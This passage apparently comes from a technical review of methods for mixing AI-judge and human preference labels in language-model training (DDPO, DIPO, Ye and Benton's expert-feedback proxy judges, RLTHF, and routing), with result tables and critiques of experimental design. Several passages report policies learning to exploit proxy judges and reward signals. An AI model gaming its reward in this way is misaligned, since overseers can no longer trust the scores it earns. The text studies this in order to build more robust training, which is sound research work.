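The model $\pi_A$ wrote the answers in the AI-labelled set, and $\pi_H$ wrote the ones that people labelled. Human-labelled pairs that resemble the AI-labelled set therefore get more weight. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 human-labelled pairs contain a very long answer, while 80% of the AI-labelled pairs do. Each of the 20 then gets a weight of about 40 and each of the others about 0.2, so the 1,000 labels give only about as much information as 31 equally weighted ones. If none of the human-labelled pairs contain a very long answer, weighting cannot make up for the missing pairs.

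DDPO also trains on a fixed set of answers, so its weights don't adjust as the policy changes. A second method, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), has the judge compare fresh answers from the policy with answers from the reference model, and recalculates the weights at every step. It maximises the estimated probability that people would prefer the policy's answer, minus a KL penalty. The human labels stay the same throughout. DIPO keeps the weights within fixed limits for stability, but its proofs assume that the weights never reach those limits. That assumption would almost certainly fail for a policy that has moved as far from its starting point as the one Dong and colleagues mentioned.

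For DDPO, Xia and colleagues prove that the trained policy's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert \hat w - w\rVert\right)$$

where $v$ measures how flexible the policy is, $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge and people disagree, and the last term reflects mistakes in estimating the weights. Cutting disagreement from 40% to 10% halves the middle term, just as four times as many human labels would.

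The proof assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula describes human choices, that some available policy matches people's true rewards, and that no answer has a probability below $\epsilon$ under the reference model. For real text, $\epsilon$ must be tiny. A 100-token answer has a probability of about $10^{-30}$ if each token has a probability of 50%, so the bound is far too loose to show how many labels a team needs. DIPO doesn't rely on Bradley-Terry and requires only that the ratios between the models' probabilities stay within limits.

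### Tests of the correction

In most of the DDPO experiments, Xia and colleagues simulated an AI judge by flipping 40% of the original labels at random, then restored the correct labels on 20% of the pairs. The original labels came from people for summaries and dialogue, and from GPT-4o-mini for continuing film reviews in a positive tone. The policies were small, with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. In another dialogue experiment, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 was the judge and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 stood in for people. The two models agreed on 62.43% of pairs.

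| Task | Source of wrong labels | DPO on mixed labels | DDPO | DPO on all correct labels | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Random flips | 83.92% | 93.30% | 96.14% | 77% |
| Summaries | Random flips | 65.00% | 78.82% | 80.37% | 90% |
| Dialogue | Random flips | 55.30% | 67.05% | 68.02% | 92% |
| Dialogue | Small AI judge | 72.26% | 79.08% | 83.70% | 60% |

The figures are win rates against the SFT model for film reviews, and against the dataset's own answers in the two experiments with human labels. The last column, calculated from the win rates, shows how much of the difference in win rate between mixed and correct labels DDPO made up.

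The method is designed to handle bias, but random flips only add noise. If people prefer the longer answer in 55% of pairs, flipping 40% of their labels lowers that share to 51%. Random flipping can never produce a judge that picks the longer answer 70% of the time. The last row is a more realistic test, because a small model's mistakes are likely to follow patterns. DDPO closed much less of the gap in that test, but other parts of the set-up changed too, so the lower figure may have several causes.

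The experiments also lack a policy trained only on the 20% of pairs with correct labels. The length example suggests that, when the judge is right on 60% of pairs, such a policy might have done as well as one that also used the judge's labels.

DIPO's results were more modest. At low sampling temperature, it beat ordinary IPO on mixed labels by 5.5 points on summaries and 3.1 on dialogue. But an older offline version of IPO did slightly better than DIPO on summaries (73.07% to 71.71%). Giving extra weight to the trusted labels raised DIPO to 77.55%. Language models supplied all the "human" labels in these runs, because no human labels exist for a policy's new answers.

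### An expert who comments on the answers

This kind of correction adjusts the training loss but does not change the judge. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) improve the judge. They consider tasks where an expert can assess answers well but has time to assess only a few.

In their main setting, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan the best first experiment for an AI safety research proposal, in about 1,000 words. The proposals, about 300 for training and 60 for testing, came from two research training programmes. The expert was the stronger Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote a detailed report on each plan and graded it from 0 to 100. A second copy of Haiku acted as a cheap proxy judge and supplied the rewards for GRPO training. One version of the loop changes only the proxy's instructions:

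1. The policy writes new plans, and the expert comments on and grades a sample of them.
2. A language model turns the comments on ten plans into a grading prompt with explicit criteria. It does this ten times, with different plans.
3. The three prompts whose grades correlate best with the expert's on 960 other plans become the proxy judge.
4. The policy trains against the proxy for 50 steps.
5. The expert grades 100 new plans. If the average has dropped clearly, the loop returns to step 1. Otherwise, training continues from step 4.

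The other version fine-tunes the proxy to reproduce the expert's full reviews. It starts with 3,000 or 6,000 reviews and adds 1,500 or 3,000 more after every 250 training steps.

Ye and Benton measured each method by the share of a performance gap it recovered. They defined 100% as the 18-point gain in Haiku's score from training directly on the expert's grades, which took on the order of 100,000 reviews. They repeated the study with Qwen3-8B writing short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert.

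| Source of the reward | Haiku 4.5, gap recovered | Expert reviews | Qwen3-8B, gap recovered | Expert reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100% | All answers | 100% | All answers |
| Proxy with the expert's instructions | 39% | Only to decide when to stop | 8% | Only to decide when to stop |
| Proxy with criteria from comments | About 35% | 30 times fewer | Up to 35% | 50 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on reviews | 100% | 10 times fewer | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
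| Proxy fine-tuned on more reviews | 100% | – | 100% | 3 times fewer |

Another baseline used the expert's comments to improve the policy's task instructions without changing its parameters. This recovered 25% of the gap for Haiku and none of it for Qwen.

For Haiku, criteria drawn from the comments were no better than the expert's original instructions. The difference between 39% and 35% amounts to less than a point on the 100-point scale, and Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. Fine-tuning made a larger difference. The criteria were based on few comments, since most of the expert's reviews were used to choose between prompts and to check whether training had gone too far.

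Putting examples of the expert's reviews in the proxy's prompt worked even worse, because the policy learned to exploit that proxy sooner. Such examples may be more useful for labelling a fixed dataset. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes giving AI labellers nearly the same guidelines as human annotators, along with up to eight examples from a trusted set.

The Qwen experiments also show how much the written comments matter. A proxy trained only on the expert's grades began to mislead the policy within 200 steps after every update, although it had as much data as the most successful version. A proxy trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on both. Part of the difference may be because the grades-only proxy produced a number directly, while the others reasoned in writing first. Liu and colleagues similarly found that judges that gave only a score were easier to exploit.

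Fresh reviews mattered too. Ye and Benton used the proxy from each round to train a new policy from scratch. The second- and third-round proxies recovered the whole gap, but the first-round proxy, which was trained only on reviews of the starting model's stories, did not. The later proxies were also trained on more reviews, so freshness may not fully explain the difference.

### What a model in the expert's place can show

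These results show that a weaker judge can learn enough from a stronger one's comments to replace it for most of the training. They don't show that the same method would work with comments from human experts. Opus wrote thousands of long reviews in one format, following one set of instructions. Human experts would write less, disagree more and change their standards over time. Even Opus's grades varied by four to five points when it graded the same story repeatedly.

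The reviews would also take a lot of work. If an expert needed 30 minutes to review a research plan, the first 3,000 reviews in the smaller fine-tuning run would take 1,500 hours. Even a tenfold reduction leaves far too many reviews for many specialised tasks.

Opus provided the grades for training the proxy and also graded the result, so recovering 100% of the gap means that Opus graded the policy as highly as one trained directly on its grades. Researchers might not have found the plans equally good. The policy could also exploit the expert's grades, because training on them for too long made its answers lose their variety, and Ye and Benton had to choose a stopping point by hand.

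### Choosing which pairs people label

Ye and Benton also tried picking the answers on which the proxy was least consistent or disagreed most with the expert. This improved the proxy no more than picking at random. But they were choosing only a handful of examples for a prompt, and selection may matter more when people supply thousands of labels.

In *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), Miranda and colleagues route each pair to either a person or an AI labeller. Their method predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on different mixtures of human and AI labels, then uses those predictions to pick a mixture, according to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Miranda and colleagues tested the method on reward models and on selecting the best of several answers, but left open whether the gains would carry over to training a policy.

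*RLTHF* uses a different rule and does train a policy. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model trained on those labels then scores the same pairs. If the labelled winner scores much higher than the loser, the label fits the general pattern and is probably right. If the scores are close or reversed, the label is suspect. The method reverses the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly and sends people the next most suspect pairs. A new reward model then trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the AI labels that look correct. After several rounds, the final reward model relabels the whole dataset for DPO.

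People labelled 6% of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, or about 9,700, and 7% of the Reddit summary pairs. The reward model's accuracy reached 89.6% and 88.0%, compared with 74.7% and 78.8% for GPT-4o's own labels. The next table sets the policies trained on mixed labels beside the two reported earlier, with win rates over the SFT model:

| Labels used for DPO | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Summaries |
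|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on suspicious pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only, after cleaning | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| Human labels only, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |

The last two rows show a weakness in the experiment. *RLTHF* first trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed the labels that didn't match the model's predictions (25% of the helpfulness and harmlessness labels and 20% of the summary labels). It treated the cleaned labels as the correct answers throughout. Each "human" label the method obtained therefore carried information from the full human dataset, which a team starting without labels wouldn't have. Labels cleaned by one reward model are also easier for another to predict.

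The cleaning also weakens this study's evidence that human labels beat AI labels on helpfulness and harmlessness. The human labels had a clear lead over GPT-4o only after cleaning. Before cleaning, the lead was 1.8 points, which could be due to chance.

Adding human labels was not enough by itself to make the method work. In a test with the smaller GPT-4o mini, the reward model's accuracy on the dialogue data was about 75% after five rounds without new human labels. With human labels added, it was 75.8%. The full method, which also repeats the human labels and leaves out doubtful AI labels, reached 87.7%.

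### When people want different things

Ding and colleagues consider a policy that should serve many people with different tastes. An AI model predicts each person's choices from a profile, and the predictions are better for some people than for others. Their method decides whose choices to collect directly. For each pair, it estimates how wrong the prediction is likely to be:

$$s = \mu(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)p^2$$

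Here $p$ is the model's predicted probability that the person prefers the first answer, and $\mu$ is the average prediction of three stronger models. If $p$ is 0.9 and $\mu$ is 0.4, $s$ is 0.49. If $p$ is 0.5, $s$ is 0.25 for any $\mu$. The method therefore checks a confident prediction that is far from the stronger models' average before an uncertain one. It can also give priority to people whose choices the model predicts badly and to a group that the developer considers important.

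With direct labels for 20% of the pairs, DPO recovered 75% to 86% of the average improvement that correct labels for every pair would have brought. Selecting the most uncertain predictions recovered 40% to 49%. In absolute terms, however, the new method led its strongest competitor by only 0.3 to 0.5 points in how well the policy predicted people's choices. Changing the priorities between groups clearly changed who received accurate labels, but it moved these scores by at most 0.13 points.

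The people in these training experiments were synthetic profiles, so the direct labels weren't human either. Thirteen human raters ranked a sample of the policies' answers by how well they suited the profiles. They gave the new method an average rank of 2.30 and the policy trained on all the correct labels an average of 2.31, but they put the latter first more often, 37.9% of the time compared with 27.3%.

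### What people supply and which errors they can catch

| | Statistical correction | Written comments | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people supply | Choices on a representative sample | Reviews, plus grades to check progress | Choices on selected pairs |
| Amount in the tests | 20% of pairs | A tenth of the reviews for Haiku | 6% to 20% of pairs |
| Freshness needed | Must cover the kinds of answers the policy writes | New reviews during training | Tested only on fixed datasets |
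| Errors it can catch | Consistent bias across many pairs | Faults that the expert notices and the proxy can learn to recognise | Labels that conflict with the general pattern or with other models |
| Errors it can miss | Bias on answers missing from the sample | The expert's own mistakes | Bias that affects most labels or is common to all the models |

Routing is the weakest of the three against a judge's consistent preference for long answers. In RLTHF, the reward model would learn that preference from the judge's labels and treat the labels that fit it as safe. It might even reverse a correct label because the judge had chosen the shorter answer. People check a small sample of the safe-looking labels, fewer than 0.1% of all pairs, but only to catch a gross mismatch between the judge and the user. The method of Ding and colleagues would detect a length bias only if the three stronger models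 didn't share it.

A representative sample can reveal such a bias even if every available model has it. But it uses most of the human labels on pairs that the judge already gets right, and it corrects the average without showing which labels are wrong. Written comments can explain a fault that nobody had thought to measure, such as a plan that sounds rigorous but couldn't be carried out. All three approaches depend on people recognising the better answer, so they don't protect against faults that people also overlook.

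Human labels collected for one purpose may be misleading for another. If a judge is wrong on 25% of all pairs but on 60% of the suspicious ones, a correction based only on the suspicious pairs would greatly overestimate its error. A team can avoid this by setting aside part of its labelling budget for pairs drawn at random from the current policy's answers. With 400 such pairs and a judge that agrees with people 73% of the time, the team could measure a 15-point length bias to within about five points. It could use its remaining labels on the kinds of pairs where the judge looks least reliable.
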